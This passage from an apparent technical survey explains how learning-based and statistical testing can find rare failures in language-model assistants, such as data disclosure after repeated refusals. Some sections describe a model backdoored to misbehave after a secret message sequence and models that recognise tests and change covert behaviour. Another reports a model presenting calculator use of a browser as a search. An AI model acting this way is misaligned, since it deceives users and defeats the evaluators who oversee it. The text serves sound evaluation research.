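Learners also spend many queries on inputs that reveal nothing new. In a network protocol, a message sent at the wrong moment may close the connection, after which every further message produces an error. In *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026) adapt L# to systems in which errors are permanent. Their learner sends inputs one at a time, ends the query at the first error and does not explore beyond it. They prove that conformance tests shortened in the same way keep their guarantee for such systems.

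The tester can save more queries by supplying a reference, an automaton that describes which sequences avoid errors. A reference is sound if every sequence it excludes leads to an error. It is complete if it excludes every sequence that leads to an error.

On an ASML model with 115 states, the learner with a sound and complete reference needed 8,368 input symbols on average, including conformance tests. Without a reference, the error-aware learner had found only 73 states when it reached the limit of one million symbols, and plain L# had found 27.

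The researchers extracted this reference from the model they were trying to learn, and they say that testers could not realistically obtain one for such a system. For TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, they wrote cautious but sound references by hand from the public standard, and these also reduced the work needed. They also had ChatGPT-5 write references from the standard, and used them with a learner that does not assume the reference is correct. This usually performed about as well as learning without a reference.

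The learner that assumes soundness can return a wrong model when its reference is wrong. Kruger and colleagues gave it two sets of flawed references. One set consisted of correct references with four altered transitions, and the other came from 10,000 random runs of each system. The final model was wrong in 56% of learning runs with the first set and 87% with the second, and the learner never detected the problem. It does not test the sequences that the reference excludes, so it cannot discover that some of them work.

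The same risk arises when a tester wrongly treats an error as permanent. An assistant platform that locks a conversation after a policy breach would suit error-aware learning, since nothing the user sends afterwards has any effect. Ordinary refusals are different because the user can ask again. Kruger and colleagues leave recoverable errors to future work. If a tester of the support assistant classed "refuse" as a permanent error, the learner would end each query at the first refusal. It would never send AAA in full, so it would miss the disclosure.

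## What a complete test suite guarantees

When the model checker finds no violation in the hypothesis, the conformance tester still has to compare the hypothesis with the real system, and it can run only finitely many input sequences. If we assume a limit on the system's size, agreement on a well-chosen set of sequences can prove that the two agree on every input sequence, including the infinitely many not tested.

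### How the W-method builds its tests

The classic way to construct such a list is the W-method. According to Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, Vasilevskii (1973) and Chow (1978) discovered it independently. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, write the tests as

*P* · *I*^(≤*k*+1) · *W*.

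Each test joins three input sequences. The first comes from *P*, which contains a sequence leading to each state of the hypothesis, including the empty sequence for the starting state. The second is any string of at most *k* + 1 inputs. The third comes from *W*, a set of distinguishing sequences. For any two states of the hypothesis, at least one sequence in *W* produces different outputs when run from each.

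The number *k* is the assumed upper limit on how many more states the system has than the hypothesis. Some papers use the letter differently. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), for example, uses *k* for the limit on the total number of states and *e* for the number of extra ones.

In the two-state hypothesis for the support assistant, *P* consists of the empty sequence, which leads to the unverified state, and V, which leads to the verified state. *W* contains only A, which distinguishes the two states because it produces a refusal in one and data in the other.

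With *k* = 0, the middle piece is either empty or a single input, which gives four options and 2 × 4 × 1 = 8 tests. From the start they are A, VA, AA and RA. After V they are VA, VVA, VAA and VRA. Five conversations are enough to run them all, because VA appears twice and some tests are the beginnings of others. None of the tests sends three As in a row while the user is unverified, so the assistant passes them all and the tester misses the fault.

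With *k* = 1, the middle piece can have up to two inputs. This gives 13 options and 26 tests, again counting duplicates. One test is AA followed by A. The hypothesis predicts three refusals, but the assistant discloses the data on the third request, so the tester finds the fault.

Now suppose the assistant gave in only after ten refusals. The shortest failing conversation would have eleven As, and the first suite to contain it would be the one with *k* = 9. That suite has 177,146 tests if there are three inputs and more than 10¹³ if there are twenty.

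| Extra states allowed (*k*) | Tests with 3 inputs | Tests with 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 42 |
| 1 | 26 | 842 |
| 2 | 80 | 16,842 |
| 3 | 242 | 336,842 |
| 9 | 177,146 | about 2.2 × 10¹³ |

At an illustrative one cent per test, the two suites in the last row would cost about $1,800 and $216 billion.

The suite also grows with the hypothesis. For a hypothesis with 30 states and 20 inputs, and a single sequence that distinguishes all the states, the tester needs 12,630 tests with *k* = 1, 252,630 with *k* = 2 and about 5 million with *k* = 3. At the same price per test, these suites cost about $126, $2,500 and $50,000. The upper estimate for building a hypothesis of this size was $180, so allowing for two extra states costs far more than learning the hypothesis.

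### Why passing proves equivalence

If the system has at most *k* more states than the hypothesis and passes every test in the suite, it gives the same outputs as the hypothesis on every input sequence. Researchers call such a suite *k*-complete. This theorem requires that no two states of the hypothesis behave identically, which is always true of hypotheses that active learners produce.

Kruger and colleagues divide the proof into two steps. The first shows that the tests reach every state of the system. Let the hypothesis have *n* states. The sequences in *P* lead to *n* states that respond differently to *W*. The system has given the same responses, so it must also have at least *n* states, and at most *k* others remain. If the tests have not yet reached all of these, at least one must be a single input away from a state already reached. Each further input therefore reaches at least one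 new state, so the tests reach every state after at most *k* further inputs.

The second step is the reason for the extra input in *k* + 1. From each state of the system, the tests try every input, compare the output with the hypothesis's output, and then use *W* to check which state the input led to. Since every transition matches, the system and the hypothesis stay in matching states however long the conversation continues.

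The real assistant has four states, two more than the first hypothesis, so the theorem guarantees detection only when *k* is at least 2, which takes at least 80 tests. The tester found the fault with *k* = 1 by luck. The version that gives in after ten refusals has 12 states, so the guarantee starts at *k* = 10, with 531,440 tests, although the suite for *k* = 9 already contains the failing conversation.

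Because *k* is counted from the current hypothesis, the same *k* covers larger systems as the hypothesis grows. After AAA, the learner proposes its three-state machine. A suite with *k* = 0 then has 12 tests, including AAAA, which refutes the machine. For the correct four-state machine, a suite with *k* = 1 has 52 tests. When the assistant passes them all, this proves that the machine is correct if the assistant has at most five states.

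### Smaller suites and their price

Most later methods keep the first two pieces of each test and use fewer sequences for the third. The Wp-method uses all of *W* after shorter middle strings, but after the longest ones it uses only the sequences needed to identify the state that the hypothesis predicts. The HSI-method gives each state its own set of distinguishing sequences and requires any two sets to share a sequence that separates their states. Test suites remain large mainly because both methods still try every middle string, and the number of these strings grows with |*I*|ᵏ.

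Kruger and colleagues instead shorten the middle piece by leaving out inputs that seem irrelevant. Their example is a coffee machine with a tea button that never dispenses tea. With *k* = 2, the full suite for one hypothesis has 112 tests. Excluding tea and espresso from the middle piece leaves 12, including a test that refutes the hypothesis.

One rule keeps an input only if it leads from some state of the hypothesis to a different state that is not a dead end. The rule does not restrict the last two inputs of the middle piece. The resulting suite is complete only if the kept inputs are enough to reach every other state of the real system.

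In the two-state hypothesis for the support assistant, A never changes the state, so the rule drops it. The shortened suite can then never contain more than three As in a row, whatever the value of *k*. It would find the original fault but not the version that gives in after ten refusals, because triggering that fault takes a longer run of As.

A tester cannot check such assumptions in a black box, so Kruger and colleagues mix restricted suites with the full one. An algorithm draws more tests from whichever suite has found counterexamples before. They tried this on 23 ASML controllers that had 25 to 289 states, using a budget of 100 million input symbols. With the mixture, they learned 12 of the controllers in at least 80% of runs, compared with 3 using the full suite alone. The mixture made little difference on smaller protocol models.

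The W-method assumes that a tester can tell whether two outputs are equal, but a judge of an assistant's free-text replies is more likely to decide whether they are similar enough. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) shows that the W, Wp and HSI methods can then lose their completeness. They remain complete if the distinguishing sequences strongly separate the states, which is a stricter condition than producing different outputs. For example, if the assistant replies "I can't share that" in one state and "I can't share that yet" in another, a lenient judge may accept either reply in place of the other, so the tester needs a different sequence to tell the states apart.

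*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders et al., 2026) extends the W-method to non-deterministic automata and to weighted automata, which assign a number to each input sequence. This does not solve the problem of an assistant that answers at random, because in both cases each input sequence still has one correct result, which the theorem assumes the tester can observe.

### Counting steps instead of states

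A limit on the number of extra states is hard to justify for most software. Vaandrager and Melse point out that each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states. Frederick Hennie was already asking in 1964 for practical experiments that would still work if the number of states grew appreciably.

Vaandrager and Melse replace the limit on the number of states with a limit on distance. They assume that a tester can reach every state of the system with a sequence from *P* followed by at most *k* inputs. They prove that the W, Wp and HSI suites for a given *k* are complete under this condition. The tests stay the same, but the guarantee covers many more systems, including every system that the older theorem covers. (Some of those do not meet the distance condition, because two sequences in *P* lead to the same state, but such systems always fail a test.)

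Their example is a learned model of the TCP server in the FreeBSD operating system, with 55 states and 13 inputs. With *k* = 2, the older theorem covers implementations with up to 57 states. The new one covers implementations with up to 9,309 states, provided that no state is more than two inputs away from the known ones.

Suppose that the tester has learned the correct four-state machine for the support assistant, and that a fourth input, X, turns on a hidden setting without changing anything else. The assistant now has eight states, four of them new. If *k* counts extra states, the tester needs *k* = 4, which means 5,460 tests. Under the distance condition, *k* = 1 is enough because each new state is one X away from a known state, and the suite has 84 tests.

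The distance condition does not help with the assistant that gives in after ten refusals. Its extra states form a chain whose last state is ten inputs from the start, so the guarantee requires *k* = 10 under either condition.

Some methods that produce smaller test suites do not provide the wider guarantee. Vaandrager and Melse give the example of a turnstile that unlocks when someone inserts a coin. The SPYH-method produces five tests for its two-state design, and these are complete for implementations with up to three states. But a faulty turnstile with five states, all within one input of the known ones, passes all five tests even though it behaves differently from the design on the sequence coin, push, coin, push. A tester who relies on the distance condition therefore needs a method for which the proof holds.

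They also give an algorithm that checks whether a set of tests meets a sufficient condition for the new guarantee. Its running time grows with the square of the number of nodes in the tree of tests, so they consider it practical for models with a few dozen states and a *k* of 2 or 3. A test set that fails the check may still be complete, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Vaandrager and Melse leave open the empirical question of how often faulty implementations of real systems satisfy the distance condition for a small *k*.

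### What no finite suite can rule out

Vaandrager and Melse, and Kruger and colleagues in their 2026 paper on error-aware learning, point out that no finite set of tests is complete without an assumption of this kind. A system can always match the hypothesis up to the length of the longest test and differ afterwards.

A system can also fail undetected on an input sequence shorter than the longest test. For any sequence that the tester has not run, alone or as the start of a longer test, a system could match the hypothesis everywhere except on that sequence, where the last input triggers a disclosure. Every completed test would give the same result on this system as on a safe one. Choosing tests adaptively does not help, because the tester would have received the same answers and made the same choices.

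The imagined system can be simple, because it only has to track how much of the special sequence the user has sent. This takes at most one extra state per input, so a system that fails only after a particular sequence of ten inputs needs at most ten extra states.

The combination locks in Wissmann's proof are machines of this kind, and Moore had already described them in 1956. Suppose an assistant accepts 20 different inputs and discloses account data only if the first six match a secret sequence. After the first wrong input, it refuses everything until the user opens a new conversation. There are 20⁶ = 64 million combinations, but the assistant has only seven states.

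Each conversation rules out only one combination. At one cent per conversation, trying every combination would cost $640,000, and the tester would have to try half of them on average.

The W-method does no better. Its first hypothesis has a single state that always refuses. A suite with *k* = 5 contains all 64 million combinations and about 3 million shorter strings, so it amounts to exhaustive search. The theorem guarantees detection only once *k* reaches 6, which takes 1.35 billion tests.

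A language model trained to misbehave after a secret series of messages would be a lock of this kind. A tester who can only send messages and read replies cannot rule out such a series without trying every possibility or assuming that none exists.

### What coverage means

In ordinary software testing, coverage usually describes what the tests exercised, such as the share of a program's lines that ran, which a tester can measure directly. In conformance testing, coverage is a conditional statement about the tested system. For the support assistant, the tester can say that it behaves like the four-state machine on every sequence of V, A and R, provided that it has at most five states. The tests establish this conditional statement, but they do not establish that the assistant has at most five states.

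The eight tests with *k* = 0 prove that the two-state model is correct if the assistant has at most two states. The assistant has four, so this guarantee does not apply, and a tester who reported only that the suite was complete would have given false assurance.

*Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* describes the number of extra states as a measure of "the uncertainty about the black-box under test". Running more tests does not remove this uncertainty. If an assistant passes with *k* = 2 and then with *k* = 3, the tester has ruled out systems with three extra states that behave differently from the model, but has learned nothing certain about systems with four.

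Evidence for a particular *k* has to come from outside the tests, such as from the source code or design documents. Without it, the tester has to guess. Pellen and colleagues, citing Meijer and van de Pol, note that a guessed limit is dangerous if too low and inefficient if too high. A company renting a language model can rarely inspect the code or weights, and it is also difficult to determine how many states such a system has.

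A test report should give *k* with the result and say whether it limits the number of extra states or their distance from known ones. It should also list the inputs, because the guarantee covers only sequences of those inputs. If the learned model satisfies the specification and the assumption about *k* is true, no sequence of those inputs fails. If the assumption is false, the tester knows only that the sequences they ran did not fail.

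### Finding deep states without a guarantee

Conformance testing can be more useful than its worst case suggests. Many testers drop the fixed limit on the middle piece and choose its length and contents at random, so even a short campaign can include some very long tests. Kruger and colleagues report that these randomised suites often find counterexamples faster than complete ones. But they give no guarantee after any finite number of tests. Even with careful record-keeping, a randomised suite becomes complete only in the limit.

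Long random tests work well when many sequences lead to the same deep state. Suppose the assistant counted all refusals in a conversation, never reset the count, and gave in after ten. A W-method suite would still need *k* = 9 and 177,146 tests to find the fault. But in a random conversation of 100 inputs, an unverified user would ask for data about 17 times on average, so most of these conversations would expose the fault. By contrast, only one sequence opens the combination lock, and a random conversation has a 1 in 64 million chance of finding it.

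Smetsers, Moerman and colleagues (2016), in *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing*, searched for inputs that trigger error statements in nine programs from the 2016 edition of RERS, the competition that also supplied some of Pellen and colleagues' models. They ran their learner with a randomised version of the Wp-method for up to about a week, without using the programs' code. The middle pieces of the tests were at least three inputs long and averaged eleven.

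They compared this with a mutation-based fuzzer, which makes small changes to earlier tests and keeps those that execute new parts of the program. It ran for about ten days. Together the two approaches triggered 273 different errors, of which the learner and its tester found 252. The fuzzer found 271, including all but two of those the learner found. Eight of the learned models had between 7,821 and 22,589 states, so the randomised tester had clearly explored the programs deeply. But the learner was still finding new states every ten minutes at the time the server restarted, so the testing was not finished.

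In a smaller experiment on the 2015 programs, they used the fuzzer's tests as counterexamples for the learner and compared the results with the W-method. The difference was largest on one program with 23 known errors:

| | W-method, depth 7 | Fuzzer's tests |
|---|---|---|
| States learned | 21 | 7,402 |
| Errors found | 1 of 23 | 21 of 23 |
| Queries | 51.7 million | 458,763 |
| Learning time | 4 hours | 16 minutes |

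On another program, increasing the W-method's depth from 1 to 8 raised the number of queries from 7,342 to 246 million, partly because the researchers also switched to a different learner. The deeper tests revealed no new states or errors. The learner found all 29 errors with the fuzzer's tests, compared with 19 without them.

These comparisons favour the fuzzer in two ways. The learning times leave out the day that the fuzzer spent preparing tests for each program. More importantly, the fuzzer used information about which parts of the code each test executed, so this was not black-box testing. A company renting a language model does not have this information. Even the provider would gain little from it, since a neural network runs largely the same code whatever the user writes. The randomised tester on the 2016 programs is therefore a better guide to what such a company could achieve.

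Complete suites can also find faults beyond the assumed limit. Vaandrager and Melse describe experiments in which Hübner and colleagues inserted faults into a train speed monitor and an airbag controller. W and Wp suites detected more of these faults than conventional random testing, even when the faulty systems fell outside the guarantee.

A test run that finds no faults is harder to interpret than one that finds some. On the nine RERS programs that came with logical requirements, Smetsers and colleagues found no counterexample to their final models in a further week of testing, and the fuzzer found none in ten days. They were confident that the models were complete, but warned that "we can never guarantee completeness with black-box techniques". Pellen and colleagues also used a randomised tester, which would have run forever, and they call any number of tests spent on checking a correct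 hypothesis "ultimately arbitrary". A tester who samples conversations from a stated distribution can at least calculate a limit on how often the hypothesis is wrong, but this still allows rare failures.

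## What random sampling guarantees about rare failures

A tester can replace the equivalence query with conversations drawn at random from a fixed probability distribution. If the hypothesis predicts the system's outputs in all of them, the tester gets a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee that, with confidence 1 − δ, the hypothesis errs on at most a fraction ε of inputs from that distribution. Leslie Valiant introduced guarantees of this kind in 1984.

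### How many conversations a check takes

If the hypothesis is wrong on more than a fraction ε of conversations, one random conversation misses the error with probability below 1 − ε. The probability that *m* independent random conversations all miss it is below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−ε*m*). With ε = 0.001 and 3,000 conversations, this probability is at most about 5%.

A learner usually submits several hypotheses, and each check gives a wrong one another chance to slip through. *On the Usability of Probably Approximately Correct Implication Bases* (2017) describes the remedy, which is to allow the *i*-th check a failure chance of only δ/2ⁱ. These chances add up to less than δ however many checks there are. Setting e^(−ε*m*) equal to δ/2ⁱ gives the number of conversations for the *i*-th check, rounded up:

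(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + *i* ln 2).

*PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015) credits this rule to Angluin. Each check needs fresh conversations, because the learner may have used earlier ones to build the hypothesis. If a conversation contradicts the hypothesis, the check ends early and the learner gets that conversation as a counterexample.

The table uses δ = 0.05, which means 95% confidence, and an illustrative price of one cent per conversation.

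| Allowed error (ε) | First check | Tenth check | Price of the tenth check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 369 | 993 | $10 |
| 0.001 | 3,689 | 9,928 | $99 |
| 0.0001 | 36,889 | 99,273 | $993 |
| 0.000001 | 3,688,880 | 9,927,205 | $99,272 |

Demanding more precision adds far more conversations than demanding more confidence. With ε = 0.001, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% only about doubles the size of the first check, to 7,601 conversations. Cutting ε to a tenth of its value means every check needs ten times as many conversations.

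The rule does not include the number of states or inputs, so the system's size matters only because a larger system can require more checks. For a machine with 30 states and 20 inputs, the learner needs at most 30 checks, and the thirtieth takes 23,791 conversations with ε = 0.001. A W-method suite that allows for two extra states takes 252,630. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) finds that the total conversations in the worst case grow with the square of the number of checks. Thirty checks could take about 412,000 conversations, although a badly wrong hypothesis usually fails within the first few.

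### What the tester gives up

In exchange, the tester no longer finds out whether the hypothesis is exactly right, the standard that *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) calls exact identification. The hypothesis may be wrong on a share ε of conversations, and the guarantee does not identify which ones. In up to one campaign in twenty, the hypothesis may be wrong on a larger share than ε.

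If the model checker finds no violation in the final hypothesis, the system can fail only on conversations where it differs from the hypothesis. The guarantee therefore limits the probability of the failure region to ε. For a service with a million conversations a day, ε = 0.001 allows up to 1,000 failures a day.

A tester could get this limit without learning a model. If 2,996 random conversations all satisfy the specification, the failure rate is below 0.001 with 95% confidence. The learned model adds a way to choose which conversations to test. The model checker can use it to predict a failure that a random sample would almost never include, as it did with AAA in the support assistant.

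### Learnability as a measure of test adequacy

Weyuker's standard of test adequacy required an exact inferred model, and the PAC framework can relax this requirement. According to *Beyond Pass/Fail*, Romanik combined the framework with software testing in the 1990s under the name "approximate testing".

*Assessing Test Adequacy for Black-Box Systems without Specifications* (Walkinshaw, 2011) turned the idea into a procedure. A generator produces two separate sets of random tests from the same distribution. A learner infers a model from the first set, and the tester measures the model's error on the second. If the error is below ε, the first set is approximately adequate. If this happens in at least a fraction 1 − δ of repeated experiments, the generator produces test sets that are "probably approximately adequate".

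Walkinshaw also calculated in advance how many tests are enough. For finite-state machines, this requires a further assumption, such as a limit on the number of states. With at most 300 states and ε = δ = 0.1, the number is 1,387,032. At the same settings, Angluin's rule needs 30 tests for its first check and about 320,000 for 300 checks, plus the learner's own queries. Walkinshaw's figure is larger because it has to cover every machine of up to 300 states that could fit the tests, whereas Angluin's rule examines one finished hypothesis at a time.

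His experiment shows that a low error rate can be misleading. He tested a simulated SSH client with 19 states, using random sequences of up to 13 inputs. After an hour he had two sets of 42,410 tests. He inferred a model from the first set, and it predicted 99.99% of the second correctly.

But the client accepted only eight of the sequences in the second test set, and the model recognised five of them. A model that rejected everything would have scored 99.98%. Walkinshaw therefore also averaged the model's accuracy on accepted sequences with its accuracy on rejected ones, which gave 0.81. A tester looking for rare disclosures faces the same problem, since a hypothesis that always predicts a refusal will score almost perfectly.

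Testers often lack the random samples that the framework requires. Fraser and Walkinshaw (2015), in *Assessing and generating test sets in terms of behavioural adequacy*, note that a developer may have only a few tests, hand-picked to reach particular branches of the code, and that splitting them in two could produce very dissimilar halves. Their earlier method followed the PAC principles strictly and led to large test sets, so they switched to cross-validation. This divides the tests into, say, ten groups, infers a model from nine, measures its accuracy on the tenth, and repeats until each group has been used to measure accuracy. The average accuracy shows how well the existing tests predict one another, but when the tests are hand-picked, it does not limit the error on inputs users might send.

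Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024) note in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* that any measure based on a second test set is circular, because the tester has no more reason to trust the second set than the first. They also note that finite-state machines are not PAC-learnable without significant extra assumptions. Learning-based testing makes such an assumption when it lets the learner choose its own queries.

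Their own solution is to predict which parts of a program's code random tests will execute. For a small program with 16 blocks of code, 199 tests are enough with ε = δ = 0.1. As with the fuzzer's coverage data, we would learn little about a language model from such predictions.

### One fault under two distributions

The 199 tests are enough for any distribution, but what they guarantee depends on the distribution the tester uses. The small program classifies triangles by their three sides. If each side is a random whole number from 1 to 10, an average of one test in 100 is an equilateral triangle. If the sides range from 1 to 100, the average falls to one in 10,000, and 199 tests have only a 2% chance of including one. The guarantee still holds, because equilateral triangles are then so rare that misclassifying all of them would stay within the permitted error.

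One version of the support assistant gives in only after ten refusals in a row, so it fails on eleven As. A tester sends it random conversations of eleven inputs, with V, A and R equally likely at each step. Only one of the 3¹¹ = 177,147 possible conversations exposes the fault. For a 95% chance of finding it, the tester needs about 531,000 conversations, three times as many as there are in the W-method suite that contains the failing one.

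Now suppose real users tend to repeat a refused request, and they send A with probability 0.8 at every step. The failing conversation then has probability 0.8¹¹, or about 8.6%. The tester needs only 34 conversations from this distribution to find the fault with 95% confidence.

A tester who used the uniform distribution with ε = 0.001 would almost certainly accept a hypothesis in which the assistant always refuses, because the first check has a 2% chance of exposing the error. The resulting guarantee would be true, since the hypothesis is wrong on fewer than six in a million conversations drawn from that distribution, but the assistant would still disclose data in one out of twelve real conversations.

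A tester can extend a guarantee from one distribution to another by bounding how many times more likely any conversation is in the second. Here the largest ratio is (0.8 ÷ ⅓)¹¹, or about 15,200, so the tester would have to divide ε by that number. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 0.1% for real users would take about 46 million uniformly sampled conversations, compared with about 3,000 sampled from the users' own distribution.

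Even with the right distribution, rare failures are still expensive to find. If a failure occurs in one in a million conversations, a tester needs to sample about 3 million to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which costs $30,000 at one cent per conversation.

### Extrapolating to deployment scale

Language models sample their answers at random, which lets testers estimate risks they have not yet observed. A prompt that produced a refusal in one test may produce a forbidden answer one time in 10,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this rate the prompt's elicitation probability. It measures how likely a forbidden answer is, even when a plain test records only that the prompt passed.

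The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow predictably with the number of prompts. They converted each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), fitted a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare such scores are, and extended the line to rarer prompts. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line for many distributions.

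In a hypothetical example, the most dangerous of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has one of 10⁻². If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in prompts, the highest probability would be 10⁻¹ among 10,000 prompts and about 0.32 among 100,000. The tester would then expect the larger set to include a prompt that fails about a third of the time, even though none of the 1,000 tested prompts has a failure probability above 10⁻².

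The method was tested on 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all asking for instructions. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, on two Claude models and their base versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000.

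The new method's estimates were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The new method was too optimistic in 34% of cases, and the simpler method in 72%.

Most of these forecasts concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a developer can compute in a single pass through the model. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and counted any that contained a telltale keyword, and the forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. A company that rents a model and sees only its text would have to sample answers this way, and would pay for at least 100 per prompt.

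The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two differ, and acknowledged that adversaries may adapt. They also tested extrapolation over at most three orders of magnitude, while deployed models answer billions of prompts a day.

A more important limitation for the faults discussed so far is that the method needs prompts that nearly fail. The invented support assistant always gives the same answer to the same conversation, so every conversation that passes has an elicitation probability of zero. Even a thousand passing conversations would give the tester no trend to extrapolate. The same is true of a language model trained to misbehave only after a secret series of messages, if that training leaves its answers to all other messages unchanged.

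### Making rare failures cheaper to measure

Measuring small elicitation probabilities by brute force is slow. Angell, Singhal and colleagues use importance sampling instead in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then sample answers from this altered version and weight each one by how much more or less likely it is under the original model. The estimates match brute-force ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so 500 answers can be enough to measure a probability of about one in 10,000.

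They also had another model reword harmful questions without trying to deceive the target. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A guarantee therefore has to specify the distribution of wordings as well as topics, because both affect the failure rate.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of 7,725 reworded questions to reliably predict the worst cases among the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test of generalisation because all the questions were rewordings of the same 309 originals. The method also requires the model's weights, so a company renting a model cannot use it.

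*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, a method that needs only prompts and replies. It turns random points in a mathematical space into prompts, which gives every prompt a definite probability. It then scores the replies for severity, keeps the prompts that drew the most severe replies, generates variations of them and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, and 30% of the prompts cross the failure threshold after three rounds, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000.

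The researchers tried this on ten open-weight models, as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 prompts. They looked for extremely long replies and, in the open-weight models, for endless repetition. The method depends on the fact that both behaviours come in degrees. If a model discloses something on the eleventh request after ten identical refusals, those refusals give no sign that the tester is getting closer.

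The choice of distribution also limits what the results mean. The prompts are strings of word fragments selected using a second language model's internal geometry, not requests that people have made. Eshra and colleagues say the probabilities are controlled reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often a failure will occur in deployment.

### Estimating averages with active testing

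Active testing also chooses inputs carefully, but its purpose is to estimate a model's average loss when only a few inputs from a large pool can be labelled with correct answers. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use a second, often smaller model to predict where the target model is likely to do badly. They sample those inputs more often, then reweight the results to keep the estimate unbiased.

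On text-classification tasks, this usually reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random selection. A 7-billion-parameter model could guide the testing of a model ten times its size. The method did worse in one case, which the researchers traced to many wrong labels in the dataset. They also developed a way to estimate the error from a single run, but its 95% intervals contained the true error only 88% of the time.

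Active testing would save money for a tester who needs to know an assistant's overall accuracy, but it estimates an average and does not search for failures. If an assistant gets 10% of questions wrong, a disclosure that happens once in a million conversations raises the error rate from 10% to 10.0001%. A tester with a few hundred labels could not detect that difference.

### Sampling from real conversations

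The obvious way to get the right distribution is to use real traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut them off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They then used an automatic judge to count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. After release, they applied the same judge to the new model's real conversations and compared the two sets of rates. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments.

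Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst forecast was for how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The researchers predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations and found it in 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, not to changes in what users asked.

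This method is also likely to miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues say that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

Recorded conversations also depend on the system that took part in them. If an earlier support assistant disclosed data on the third request, its logs might contain no conversation with ten refusals. Replaying those logs would then never reveal that a new assistant discloses data after ten refusals.

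A company renting a model has no access to the provider's logs, though it may have its own. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. With WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, so the public data were still useful for common failures.

### When the model recognises a test

A language model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. The test conversations then differ from real ones in a way that affects the results, even if they cover the same topics.

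Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real use. The traditional tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. GPT-5.2 labelled transcripts from the simulated deployments as tests at a rate close to that for real use.

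A PAC guarantee established on tests could fail to hold for real users. Conversations that GPT-5.2 judged to be real make up about 95% of real traffic but at most 1.1% of the traditional tests. A hypothesis could be wrong on every such conversation and still meet a guarantee with ε = 0.02 on the tests. This worst case would occur only if the model behaved differently whenever it saw no signs of a test.

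In *EvalDetectBench*, a project involving the UK AI Security Institute, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured more broadly how well models distinguish test transcripts from real ones. They showed 12 models a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial model families.

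The measurement depends on which data is used. Li and colleagues found that the model that wrote the replies accounted for 11% of the variation in the ratings of real transcripts. Replies written by Claude models tended to look more like real use, whichever model was judging.

A model can recognise a test without acting on it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments suggesting that recognising a test and changing behaviour in response can vary partly independently, but it also cites evidence of a direct effect. In tests for scheming, a model's explicit reasoning about being evaluated could reduce its covert actions, and removing this reasoning could increase them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would be unreliable.

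Learning-based testing may be especially easy to recognise because its adapter repeatedly sends the same few sentences in orders that no customer would choose. The learner needs this repetition to tell states apart. Replaying real conversations would make the tests less conspicuous, but the learner could no longer choose its own queries.

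## Turning conversation into a finite alphabet

The adapter translates between the learner's symbols and real messages, and it produces the few sentences that make a learning-based test easy to recognise. It is the part of the loop that testers have to change most when they move from network protocols to language models, because a conversation, unlike a protocol, doesn't define its messages precisely.

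### How protocol testers shrink their messages

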